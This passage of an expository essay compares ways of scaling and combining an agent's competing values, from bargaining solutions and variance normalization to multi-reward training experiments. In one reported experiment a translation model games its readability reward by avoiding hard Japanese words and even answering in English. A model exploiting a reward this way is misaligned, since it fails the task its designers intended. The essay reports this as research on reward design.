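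The mathematician Lloyd Shapley used this kind of scaling much earlier. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, credits him with showing in 1969 that the Nash solution is the only scale-independent one that, for some scaling of the utilities, maximizes both the total gain and the smallest gain.

Suppose the assistant's fallback is idling, which scores 0 on finishing and 4 on caution. Option b then gains 90 on finishing and nothing on caution, while e gains nothing on finishing and 6 on caution. No single option improves on idling for both values, so every product of gains is zero or negative until we allow lotteries. A lottery that picks b with probability p and e otherwise gains 90p on finishing and 6(1 − p) on caution. The product is 540·p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 1/2. Lotteries involving the other options do no better, so the solution is an even lottery between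 b and e, which gains 45 on finishing and 3 on caution.

Using these gains as units makes r equal to 45/3, or 15. This is the threshold at which b and e tie, with 150 points each. Every lottery between them also scores 150, so maximizing the sum doesn't favor the even one. An agent that learned only the scale could choose b every time.

The scale in this case is an output of the bargain. Moving from b to e gains 6 points of caution and loses 90 points of finishing, so r is 90/6, or 15. If we changed the weights, the probabilities in the lottery would change, but a point of caution would still count as much as 15 points of finishing in the weighted sum. Each value's unit also depends on the other value's scores. If b's caution score were 8 instead of 4, the Nash solution would be b for certain, with gains of 90 and 4. The unit of finishing would double from 45 to 90 although no finishing score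 had changed, and r would be 22.5. An agent has to solve the bargaining problem before it knows the scale, so the scale can't help it find the solution.

Because the Nash solution ignores units, it ignores real differences in stakes. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* illustrates this with 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, which wastes $500 million. If Bob can also pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and they split the billion dollars. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) makes a similar point about an item worth $100 to one person and $50 to another. Giving the item to the first person seems reasonable, but a rule that ignores scale must treat the case as if both valued it at $50. An agent could arrange payments like Bob's between two of its values only if it controlled some resource, such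 as its working hours, whose worth to each value was proportional to the amount.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. They divided each party's gain by the largest gain it could get without leaving anyone else below the fallback, and chose the best outcome at which these fractions are equal. With idling as the fallback, the assistant's largest possible gains are 90 and 6, so their solution is again the even lottery.

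The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can differ when the range of possible outcomes has a curved edge. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers two people dividing a pie. One person's utility equals their share, and the other's is the square root of their share. The Nash solution gives the first person 2/3 of the pie. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives that person 0.618 of it, and both people then have a utility of 0.618. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes the Nash solution as generally more responsive to a bargaining advantage.

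Neither solution behaves like an ordinary sum of utilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds both inconsistent with its conditions for rational group preferences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain how the Nash solution violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It can rank a lottery between two equally ranked options above either one.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the drawback with James, who is unsure whether money does more good spent on poverty or animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split their donations. With suitable theories and a suitable fallback, splitting is optimal under the Nash solution, but so is tossing a coin and giving everything to the winning cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin toss.

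### What the fallback decides

In a negotiation between people, the fallback is what would happen if the talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if it failed. They suggest several possible fallbacks, including the worst score on each value, the random dictator and doing nothing. With equal weights, these fallbacks give the assistant the following Nash solutions.

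| Fallback | Chance of b | Chance of e | Expected finishing | Expected caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score on each value (0, 0) | 83% | 17% | 75 | 5 |
| Random dictator (50, 5) | 69% | 31% | 62.5 | 5.8 |
| Idling (0, 4) | 50% | 50% | 45 | 7 |

In all three cases r is 15, because every solution is a lottery between b and e. The fallback determines how the gains are split between the values. Caution does best when the fallback is idling, because idling already gives caution 4 points and gives finishing none. Whoever sets the fallback can determine the whole result. If the fallback were a, the solution would be a, because any other outcome would leave finishing worse off. If it were e, the assistant would always choose e.

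Garrabrant thinks the fallback is easier to settle than the units, and suggests looking for a default world in which every value is at least acceptably satisfied. Idling is a natural default for software waiting for instructions, but less so for an assistant halfway through moving a database, because stopping then could be bad for both values.

The worst score on each value is a risky fallback because a disastrous option can change it. Adding g lowers caution's fallback from 0 to −90. Option a then has gains of 100 and 90, and b has gains of 90 and 94. The products are 9,000 and 8,460, so a wins, as it does under range normalization when g widens the range. When finding the worst scores, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend ignoring any option if another available option or lottery does better on one value and no worse on any other. This excludes g and keeps the fallback at 0 on both values.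 They note that someone who normalizes by range or variance can restrict the options in the same way.

We could also keep the fallback and add the scaled utilities, as in the last row of the first table. Armstrong proposed this in *Gains from trade*, and *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* calls it the mutual worth solution. Each value's unit is the distance from the fallback to that value's best outcome. Unlike the Nash solution, this sum can leave a party below the fallback. Suppose two people each own one unit of a resource. The first values every unit equally. The second values anything beyond the first unit only a ninth as much, and anything beyond 1.9 units not at all. The first person could gain at most 1 from controlling everything and the second at most 0.1, so the rule multiplies the second person's utility by ten. Moving resources to the second person then increases the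 sum until that person has 1.9 units and the first has 0.1. The Nash solution would leave both with their original unit, because neither can gain unless the other loses.

A bad choice of fallback can also give a theory with very little credence complete control. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores two options 1 and 0, and scores the fallback −1,000. A theory with 1% credence scores the same options 0 and 1, and the fallback −0.1. The Nash solution is to choose the second option with probability 1, because switching from the first option to the second reduces the first theory's gain over the fallback by only about 0.1% (from 1,001 to 1,000) but makes the second theory's gain eleven times as large (from 0.1 to 1.1). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether realistic cases have this structure.

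They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the sum, partly because its results depend on how the agent groups its decisions. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless people or work on preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The two theories disagree about both decisions, but the donation matters much more under utilitarianism and the killing matters much more under common-sense morality. If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, with the worst scores as the fallback, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives an expected score of 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both decisions together, she lets the two people die and funds the work on extinction, which scores 9 on both theories.

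## Over which options, and when, should a value's spread be measured?

Jenny's bargain came out differently when she took her two decisions together instead of one at a time. The same can happen with range and variance normalization, because both depend on a list of options. Narrow normalization measures each value's spread afresh in every decision, using only the options available then. Broad normalization measures it once, over the options the agent might face in any decision, and then keeps the units fixed. The terms come from Amartya Sen. Lockhart's principle is narrow, while Hausman's use of a person's full ranking is broad.

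### A cycle among three options

An appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses an example with three theories and three options to prove that narrow methods can make an agent's choices cyclical.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent can choose only between two options. Whether the method equalizes range, variance or some other measure of spread, it then scales each theory's gap between the options to the same size. An option's total is therefore the agent's credence in the theories that prefer it, as under Lockhart's principle. R and T prefer B to A, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. R and S prefer C to B, so C wins by 0.7 to 0.3. S and T prefer A to C, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The agent thus picks B over A, C over B and A over C.

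If we measure the spread over all three options and keep the units, the cycle disappears. Each theory's scores are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so range and variance normalization both give the three theories equal units. The totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, and the agent follows this ranking whichever pair it faces. The two approaches disagree only about A and C. Under R, C scores two points more than A, while under S and T, A scores one point more than C. Weighted by credence, these gaps come to 0.8 in favor of C and 0.6 in favor of A. Narrow scaling makes the three gaps equal, even though R's is twice as large as each of the others.

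An agent with cyclical preferences might pay a little to exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up where it started with less money. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that such an agent can be exploited this way, and cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed's argument that it could avoid exploitation by regulating its own choices. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that a very small amount of reasoning backward from later choices defeats Ahmed's argument.

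Narrow scaling also lets an option the agent would not choose affect its decision. When A, B and C are all available, the agent picks C, but if B becomes unavailable, it switches to A. MacAskill and his co-authors acknowledge this fault and aren't sure how serious it is.

### Stakes that differ between decisions

Suppose nine in ten of the software assistant's decisions are routine and the rest are risky. Finishing has a range of 100 points in both kinds, while caution has a range of 1 point in routine decisions and 91 in risky ones. With narrow range normalization, a point of caution is worth 100 points of finishing in a routine decision, where the options barely differ in caution, but only about 1.1 in a risky one, where they differ widely.

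The broad version that Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend gives each value the same expected range (or variance) over the sets of options the agent might face. Caution's expected range is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91, or 10, so a point of caution is worth 10 points of finishing in every decision. Risky decisions then involve much higher stakes for caution than routine ones, as they should.

Ignoring the difference in stakes can leave an agent worse off on all its values. Suppose the assistant faces these two decisions, and its scores add up across them.

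| Decision | Option | Finishing | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Specialize | 100 | 0 |
| First | Compromise | 1 | 1 |
| First | Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Specialize | 0 | 100 |
| Second | Compromise | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Idle | 0 | 0 |

In the first decision, narrow range normalization divides finishing by 100 and caution by 1. Specializing scores 1 and compromising scores 1.01, so the assistant compromises. The second decision swaps the two values, so the assistant compromises again. It ends up with 2 points on each value, but specializing both times would have given it 100 on each. Narrow variance normalization leads to the same two choices.

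Gustafsson found a similar problem for agents whose credences change. In his example, an agent divides its credence equally between two theories and is about to hear news that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the theory the news favours and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. With only these two options, the agent will take the risky one under either narrow range or narrow variance normalization. If the first theory is true, the news has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so the agent's plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while the safe option is worth 4. The same is true for the second theory, so the agent knows before hearing the news that its plan is worse on both theories.

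In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow normalization, although MacAskill and Ord also co-wrote a paper published the same year that recommends the broad kind. The book proposes variance normalization only for theories that can't really be compared. It argues that there is no fact about whether a decision has higher stakes under one such theory than under another, so a narrow method can't get the stakes wrong. But this doesn't answer Gustafsson, who calculates each expected value within a single theory. It doesn't help the assistant either, since 2 points of finishing are worse than 100 however finishing compares with caution.

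Their case for narrow normalization is stronger on practical grounds. An agent can usually list the options in front of it, but it may not know where they rank among all the options it could ever face. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* concedes this, but says it is describing which choice is correct, not how to find it. But someone building an agent needs a number, and that number can be sensitive to rough estimates. If only one decision in a hundred were risky, caution's expected range would be 1.9 instead of 10, and a point of caution would be worth about 53 points of finishing.

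*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) shows how much an estimate of this kind can matter. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce reusable solvers, and divided part of the reward by an estimate of how large that part could get. In one experiment, changing only the formula for this estimate lowered the average pass rate over three runs from about 98% to 70%. Two runs fell to between 55% and 58%, while the third stayed at 98.5%, so the effect also depended heavily on chance.

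### How much should each option count?

To calculate a mean or variance over many decisions, we need a measure over options, which gives each option a share, with all the shares adding up to 1. MacAskill and colleagues compare an option's share to the area it takes up on a map of all the possibilities. Splitting an option in two also splits its area, so duplicates like d and f no longer affect the variance.

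The measure also determines how much a disaster affects the scale. Option g from earlier scores 0 on finishing and −90 on caution. If it has probability p and the other six options share the rest equally, variance normalization gives the following results.

| Probability of g | r | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | e |
| 0.00001 | 15.4 | e |
| 0.001 | 10.9 | b |
| 1/7 | 1.35 | a |

Without g, the variance of caution is about 8.6. Since g is about 94 points below the mean, giving it a probability of 0.001 adds 0.001 × 94², or about 8.9, which more than doubles the variance. A probability of 0.00001 adds only 0.09. The assistant switches from e to b when the probability of g passes about one in 15,000, and from b to a at about one in 27. Its choice among the six ordinary options therefore depends on the assumed frequency of an option it would never choose.

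Few designers could say whether such a disaster is more or less common than one in 15,000. The threshold also depends on how bad the disaster is. If g scored −900, the switch from e to b would come at about one in 1.4 million. Mean absolute difference normalization, which doesn't square distances, switches at about one in 500 for the original g. Range normalization doesn't use these probabilities, but someone still has to decide whether to include g in the list.

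One candidate for the measure is the agent's current credence about which options it will face. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reject this because the measure would change as the agent learned and made decisions. The agent might then have to choose one option knowing that, after choosing, it would wish it had picked another. They instead propose the agent's fundamental prior, its credence before it has any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that the right choice now should depend on what an agent's priors were, and cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that the only justification for the measure is that the theory needs one.

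*Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests either giving simpler policies more weight or counting all policies equally. In the discussion of the essay, Christiano recommends another measure for anyone who uses a mean or variance. It picks one of the agent's values at random and counts the policy that value prefers. For the assistant, this puts half the weight on a and half on e. The standard deviations are then 50 and 5, so r is 10 and b wins. Like the random dictator, this measure is unaffected by the disaster but has difficulty with tied favourites. It also ignores every option that no value ranks first, including b.

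### Before or after learning?

Broad normalization requires the agent to fix its units at some point, and what it knows then can matter a great deal. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, raised this problem in a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* about an agent that normalizes while unsure how large the universe is and later finds out.

Suppose the agent has two values, total utilitarianism and the welfare of its family. If it spent everything on its family, the gain would be 1 whatever the size of the universe. If it spent everything on total utilitarianism, the gain would be 1 in a small universe and 1,000,000 in a large one. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the universe is large, so the expected gain for total utilitarianism is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 10,000. The agent uses this as the unit for total utilitarianism and 1 as the unit for its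 family's welfare.

| The universe turns out to be | Scaled gain for total utilitarianism | Scaled gain for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 1 |
| Small | 0.0001 | 1 |

An agent that sets the unit before it learns the universe's size puts nearly all its effort into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be large, and almost none if it turns out to be small. An agent that waits until it knows the size would use a unit of 1,000,000 in the large universe and 1 in the small one. The scaled gain would then be the same in both, so learning that it could do a million times as much good would not change how it divided its effort.

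Armstrong replied that an agent could calculate a separate unit for each possible size of universe, which has the same effect as waiting. He noted that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones. Averaging the separately scaled utilities also gives a different result from scaling the average, and he didn't see an obvious way to fix this.

Judged before the agent learns the universe's size, waiting until afterwards to fix the units is worse for both values. Suppose an agent that waits divides its resources evenly. The expected gain is then about 5,000 for total utilitarianism and 0.5 for the family. An agent that fixes the units first gives everything to total utilitarianism in a large universe and everything to the family in a small one, so the expected gains are 10,000 and 0.99, nearly twice as much for each.

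Fixing the units early is therefore like a trade in which each value gives up influence where it has less to gain. But there is a 99% chance that the universe is small, in which case total utilitarianism has given up its influence and gained nothing in return. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai considers whether total utilitarians in a small universe should act as if they had made the trade, since they should have made it when they could. Dai acknowledges that they may not accept this.

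Gustafsson objects to privileging any single moment in this way. If an agent fixes its units at the start, its later choices can depend on options it no longer has, and he sees no reason why those options should still matter. Yet recalculating the units in each decision leads to plans that are worse on every theory. He points out that an agent can avoid both problems by using the same exchange rate throughout, even if the rate is arbitrary. This is a reason to keep the rate fixed, but it doesn't help the agent choose one.

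### From training to use

Engineers who combine learned scores must also choose between fixed and changing units. *SCORE* (2025) guides audio generation with two reward models, which are programs trained to judge outputs. One rates how well a sound matches a text description on a scale from 0 to 1. The other rates its quality from 0 to 10, with most scores between 5 and 7. The method normalizes the scores of new audio using each model's mean and variance from a training set. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead recalculates each reward's mean and standard deviation for every batch, so its normalization is narrow.

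When units are fixed, the choice of data used to measure them matters a great deal. *Reward-Weighted Sampling* (2025) gives means and standard deviations for six reward models that judge text, all measured on one validation set. The standard deviations run from 0.14 to about 1,697. If we took the models with the smallest and largest standard deviations, divided each one's scores by its standard deviation, and added the results, one raw point from the first model would count as much as about 12,000 from the second. The less the validation set resembles the text the models later judge, the less reliable that rate is.

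The match tends to worsen during training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a model gradually produces responses unlike those its reward model learned from, which can make the scores inaccurate or easier to exploit. It recommends tracking the distribution of scores and documenting the normalization as part of the reward function.

Reward models can also differ in how they use their scales. *RewardVerse* (2026) used the same test set to compare six models that judge video. Most of them gave scores in a narrow band or clearly higher or lower than human ratings. A learned value might have a small spread because the options barely differ, or because the model rarely gives scores near the ends of its scale. If the model's scores became more compressed on unfamiliar inputs, a unit measured earlier would be too large, and the value would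 lose influence even though its importance had not changed.

A score far outside the earlier range does more damage. Suppose the assistant learned caution from options that scored between 0 and 10, and then meets an unfamiliar option, h. It correctly scores h at 0 on finishing but mistakenly scores it at 200 on caution. With r fixed at 15.5, h gets about 3,100 points and e gets 155, so the assistant chooses h. If it recalculates the variances with h on the list, r falls to about 0.65. Option h still wins, but with only 131 points to a's 100. With narrow range normalization, h and a tie.

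Recalculating therefore limits the margin by which a mistaken high score can win, but it also lets the mistake affect comparisons that don't involve h. If the error instead gave h a score of −900, an assistant with a fixed unit would reject h and otherwise choose as before. With a recalculated variance, r would fall to about 0.14, caution would almost stop mattering, and a would win. The fixed unit handles this error better, but mistaken high scores are most likely to determine what the assistant does, because it looks for the highest total.

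A designer could keep the unit fixed and limit each score to the range seen in training. Option h would then score 10 on caution and tie with e. But the same limit would raise option g, which wrecks the system, from −90 to 0, so it would score no worse on caution than option a.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Every normalization discussed so far has let some apparently irrelevant option affect the result. Armstrong remarks that this is unavoidable unless one value dictates or the agent ignores unanimous preferences. The remark is closely related to Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can at once work for every set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid a dictator and compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two.

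The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits Sen with showing in 1970 that utilities which record strength of preference don't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless we can also compare them between people. These utilities contain more information than rankings, but strength of preference shows up only in comparisons with further options, which a rule that ranks each pair of options separately can't use.

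In the cycle among A, B and C, for example, comparing the options two at a time respects unanimity and uses only the scores of the two options being compared. No single theory determines every result, since none has a credence above one half, but the agent has no consistent ranking.

The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that the impossibility would also hold if the group, like its members, had to express its preferences as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved that the conjecture holds if we add an axiom of continuity, but not without it. Continuity roughly means that very small changes in people's preferences can't make the group's preferences jump.

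It is debatable whether Arrow's conditions suit values within a single agent. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Susan Hurley's argument that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a procedure for weighing such criteria doesn't need to work for every possible set of rankings. This seems right for an agent whose component utilities are already fixed, but it is less helpful to a designer who must choose a normalization before training determines what the agent will value.

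The main ways of combining values each give up a different condition.

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Narrow normalization, comparing two options at a time | A consistent ranking |
| Narrow normalization over all the available options | Independence from the other available options |
| Broad normalization | Independence from options outside the decision |
| Units set by two named outcomes | Independence from the scores of those two outcomes |
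| Always following the value with the most weight | Any say for the other values, except in ties |
| A fixed exchange rate between raw scores | Indifference to how each utility function is written |

With broad normalization, taking an unchosen option off the current list doesn't change the choice, because the units stay the same. But if caution's scores changed for options the assistant isn't currently facing, caution's unit would change, and the choice might too. With a fixed exchange rate between the values, neither change would affect the choice, but the values' preferences don't determine that rate.

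## What happened when learning systems normalized their values or rewards?

Engineers have normalized values when an agent acts and rewards while a model is being trained. Some agents learn a separate estimate of how good every action is for each value, then scale and add these estimates whenever they act. In other systems, several reward functions score a model's output during training, and the training program combines the scores into one number before adjusting the model. The trained model then acts without the reward functions. Experiments with rewards show how scaling affects what a model learns, but they don't show that the trained model has a separate value for each reward.

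### Modules with their own rewards

In modular reinforcement learning, a designer divides a problem into parts and trains a module on each, with its own reward. An arbitrator then combines the modules' preferences to choose an action. For the software assistant, one team could build a module for finishing and another a module for caution.

If all the modules work towards the same goal, their scores estimate the same quantity and the arbitrator can add them. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that modules with different and possibly conflicting goals describe practical problems more realistically. Such modules' scores have no shared unit. Gupta, Anand and colleagues, in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, want an arbitrator that combines modules coherently even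 if different people wrote them and their reward scales don't match. Without one, adding a module could mean retuning the rewards of all the others.

### Variance normalization and the trolley

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman carried out an early test of variance normalization inside an agent in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Their agent's values are moral theories. For each theory, it learns an action value Q(s, a), which is the total choiceworthiness it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

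C₁·(Q₁(s, a) − μ₁(s))/σ₁ + C₂·(Q₂(s, a) − μ₂(s))/σ₂ + …

Here C is the agent's credence in a theory, and μ(s) is the theory's average score for the actions available in state s. To find σ, we take the variance of the theory's scores across the actions in each state, average it over the states the agent visits, and take the square root. Ecoffet and Lehman call the method Variance-SARSA. Because σ is computed over many states, this is a broad normalization, and a theory has more influence in states where more is at stake according to that theory.

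They tested the method on trolley problems in a small grid world. A trolley heads towards X people, where X ranges from 1 to 10, and the agent can divert it towards one person. The utilitarian theory's score falls by one point for each person harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so its score falls by one point if the agent diverts the trolley and stays the same if the agent does nothing.

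If the agent has equal credence in the theories and adds their raw scores, it should divert the trolley whenever X is above 2. Writing the deontological penalty as 10 points instead of 1 raises this threshold to 11, so the agent should never divert the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman found that this change had a large effect on an agent trained on raw scores but did not affect an agent that used Variance-SARSA.

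Treating each episode as a single choice between the two outcomes shows roughly how the method behaves. If X is spread evenly between 1 and 10, the utilitarian unit is about 2.6 and the deontological unit is 0.5. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6.2. When X is 2, it needs a credence of about 84% in utilitarianism to divert the trolley, but when X is 10 it needs only about 37%. The trained agents also needed less credence as more lives were at stake, a pattern that narrow normalization would not produce.

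In another version, the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" that scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Both theories rank this option last, but adding it changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing in many cases. In the simplified calculation, the units grow to about 140 for the utilitarian theory and 4.5 for the deontological one. The agent then needs a credence of 78% in utilitarianism to divert the trolley even when X is 10, and with equal credences it never does. Adding the disaster g had the same effect on the assistant's caution.

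Removing the doomsday option before measuring the variance would solve the problem here. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that if a third theory favoured doomsday, even a tiny credence in that theory would make the option relevant again and restore its effect on the units. They suggest measuring variance only over actions the agent takes, but they did not test this.

Each result comes from one training run in a very simple environment, with theories that the researchers wrote by hand. The experiments show that a learning agent can use variance normalization over a series of decisions, and that the known problem with irrelevant options remains after training. They don't test the method on values that an agent has acquired for itself.

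### Estimating a value that shares control

In a series of decisions, how good an action is for one value depends on what the agent will do next, which its other values will also influence. This problem doesn't arise with a single choice.

Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate this with a guard who protects a large man beside the track. The agent can stop the trolley by pushing the man in front of it, but must lie to the guard first. The lie itself doesn't matter under the utilitarian theory, but under the deontological theory it is bad, and pushing the man is much worse. Lying and then not pushing is the worst plan, since it breaks a rule and saves nobody.

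Q-learning, a standard method, often produced this plan. It estimates the utilitarian value of lying by assuming that the next action will be the best one for utilitarianism, which is to push. This makes the utilitarian score for lying high enough to determine the first action. The deontological theory then determines the second, and the agent leaves the man alone. SARSA instead estimates each action's value from the action the agent actually takes next. With SARSA, the agent almost never lied without pushing, and Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the few remaining cases to unstable training.

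Scaling the scores correctly would not have prevented the mistake, because the scores themselves were wrong. The software assistant could make a similar mistake if its finishing module gave a high score to starting a risky migration that the assistant would later stop halfway out of caution.

### Votes with a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman compared Variance-SARSA with a method they call Nash voting. It gives each theory an equal budget for voting for or against actions and multiplies the votes by the agent's credence in the theory. A separate network casts each theory's votes and learns to get the best results for that theory. This avoids choosing a unit, because multiplying a theory's scores by ten doesn't change its budget.

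The networks learned to vote tactically. When an episode contained only one decision, each had a reason to use all its votes, however small the difference between the options. The theory with the higher credence therefore always won, whether one extra life was at stake or nine. When an episode contained two trolley problems, and the number of people in the second was unknown in advance, the networks learned to save some votes if little was at stake in the first, which made the agent somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

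Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In one experiment, the agent could push a large man, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit X people.

| Theory | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is above 2, diverting the trolley is the second-best option under both theories. Apart from minor artefacts, agents trained with Nash voting never chose it, but they occasionally did if each network had been trained without information about which theory it would face. Variance-SARSA chose it whenever the credences were fairly similar. In a simplified calculation with X at 10, Variance-SARSA diverts the trolley for any credence in utilitarianism between about 14% and 80%.

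Nash voting did better when the agent could trigger doomsday, because adding that option didn't affect its other choices. But training was often unstable. When results kept changing, Ecoffet and Lehman showed the ones they judged to best represent the equilibrium, so the finer details of those experiments are not strong evidence.

The two methods are closely related, because honest voting with equal budgets leads to variance normalization. Suppose that each vote uses up an amount of a theory's budget equal to the square of the vote's size, and that honest votes must be a positive affine transformation of the theory's action values, (Q − β)/α. Changing β doesn't affect the decision, so the theory can use the least budget by setting β to its average action value in each state. It then has the most influence if α is as small as its budget allows. If every theory has the same budget, this makes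 α proportional to the standard deviation. The proof assumes that the votes don't affect which states the agent visits.

It also matters whether credence determines the size of a theory's budget or the weight of its votes. Suppose casting n votes uses n² of a theory's budget, and the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. If credence sets the budget, the theories can cast √0.6 and √0.4 votes, or about 0.77 and 0.63, and utilitarianism wins. If we split deontology into two versions with 20% credence each, together they can cast 2 × √0.2 votes, or about 0.89, and deontology wins although its preferences haven't changed. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

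### Units that never settle

Variance-SARSA sets its units by measuring variance over the states an agent visits, but those units also affect which states the agent visits. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which this feedback loop prevents the agent from ever settling on a policy.

The agent has equal credence in two theories. It first goes left or right, then makes one more choice between two actions. The table shows the gap between the two available actions on each theory.

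| Decision | Gap on theory 1 | Gap on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 100, favouring right | 100, favouring left |
| After going left | 4 | 20 |
| After going right | 20 | 4 |

With two options, the variance is the square of half the gap. If the agent goes left, theory 1's variances are 2,500 and 4, which average 1,252, and theory 2's are 2,500 and 100, which average 1,300. Theory 1 therefore has the smaller unit, and its preference for right outweighs theory 2's preference for left. But once the agent goes right, the averages swap, theory 2 has the smaller unit, and the agent switches back to left.

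An agent that went left half the time would have equal units for both theories and a stable policy. Variance-SARSA can't learn that policy because it always picks the action with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman outline a variant that can learn random policies and expect it to settle, but they did not test it. The variances did settle in their experiments.

Once the units stop changing, acting on the scaled sum is equivalent to having a single reward. Ecoffet and Lehman cite a 2003 result by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars which implies that SARSA would learn the same behaviour from one reward, the sum of the theories' rewards weighted by C/σ. An observer could not tell from behaviour alone whether an agent kept its values separate. Keeping them separate does, however, let a designer change their weights after training. Ecoffet and Lehman allowed for this by training their networks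 on many different credences. The agent also had to learn how each theory's variance depends on the credences, because the credences affect which states it visits.

### Scaling rewards during training

Most recent experiments concern rewards for training language and image models. Many of them use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. GRPO then calculates

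advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

and adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

When there are several rewards, researchers usually add them first and then apply this formula to the total. Dividing the total by its standard deviation rescales every reward by the same factor, so it doesn't correct any imbalance between them. *MO-GRPO* applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results, which normalizes each reward's variance within each group.

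The paper proves that a reward's spread affects its correlation with the advantage in the same way that a component utility's spread affects its influence on a total. In its simulated example, two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. If we add them directly, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. Scaling each reward separately makes the correlations equal.

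An experiment on English-to-Japanese translation shows the effect this imbalance can have. The two rewards were an automatic measure of translation quality and a measure of how easy the Japanese was to read. A separate language model, not used in training, judged how often each trained model's translations were better than the original model's.

| Model | Training | Translation quality | Readability | Judge's win rate |
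|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | Rewards added directly | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | Rewards scaled separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | Rewards added directly | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | Rewards scaled separately | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | Rewards added directly | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
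| Sarashina | Rewards scaled separately | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

When the rewards were added directly, Llama learned to improve its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words. In one example it answered in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. With separate scaling, it wrote in Japanese and its translation quality stayed slightly above its starting level.

The two reward scores don't fully explain the judge's verdicts. Separate scaling left Qwen's scores almost unchanged, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. Training may have improved something that neither reward measured well, or the verdicts may reflect the judge's own biases. Direct addition also wasn't always harmful, since the judge preferred the resulting Sarashina model to the original.

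Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-GRPO*, found a similar imbalance in a model that generates images containing coloured text. They rewarded it for spelling the text correctly, using the right colour and making a good picture. Adding the rewards directly raised the spelling score from 0.65 to 0.94 and the colour score from 0.81 to 0.95, but the picture score rose only from 22.2 to 22.6. Their full method, which scaled each reward separately and changed how the model explored possible images, raised the picture score to 23.3 with almost no change in the other two. In a separate test, the change in exploration improved picture quality only modestly until they added the separate scaling.

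Lyu and colleagues divided the picture score by 26 before adding it to the other rewards. Without that division, the same differences in picture quality would have counted 26 times as much, which shows how arbitrary a raw sum can be.

### A lower weight that changed little

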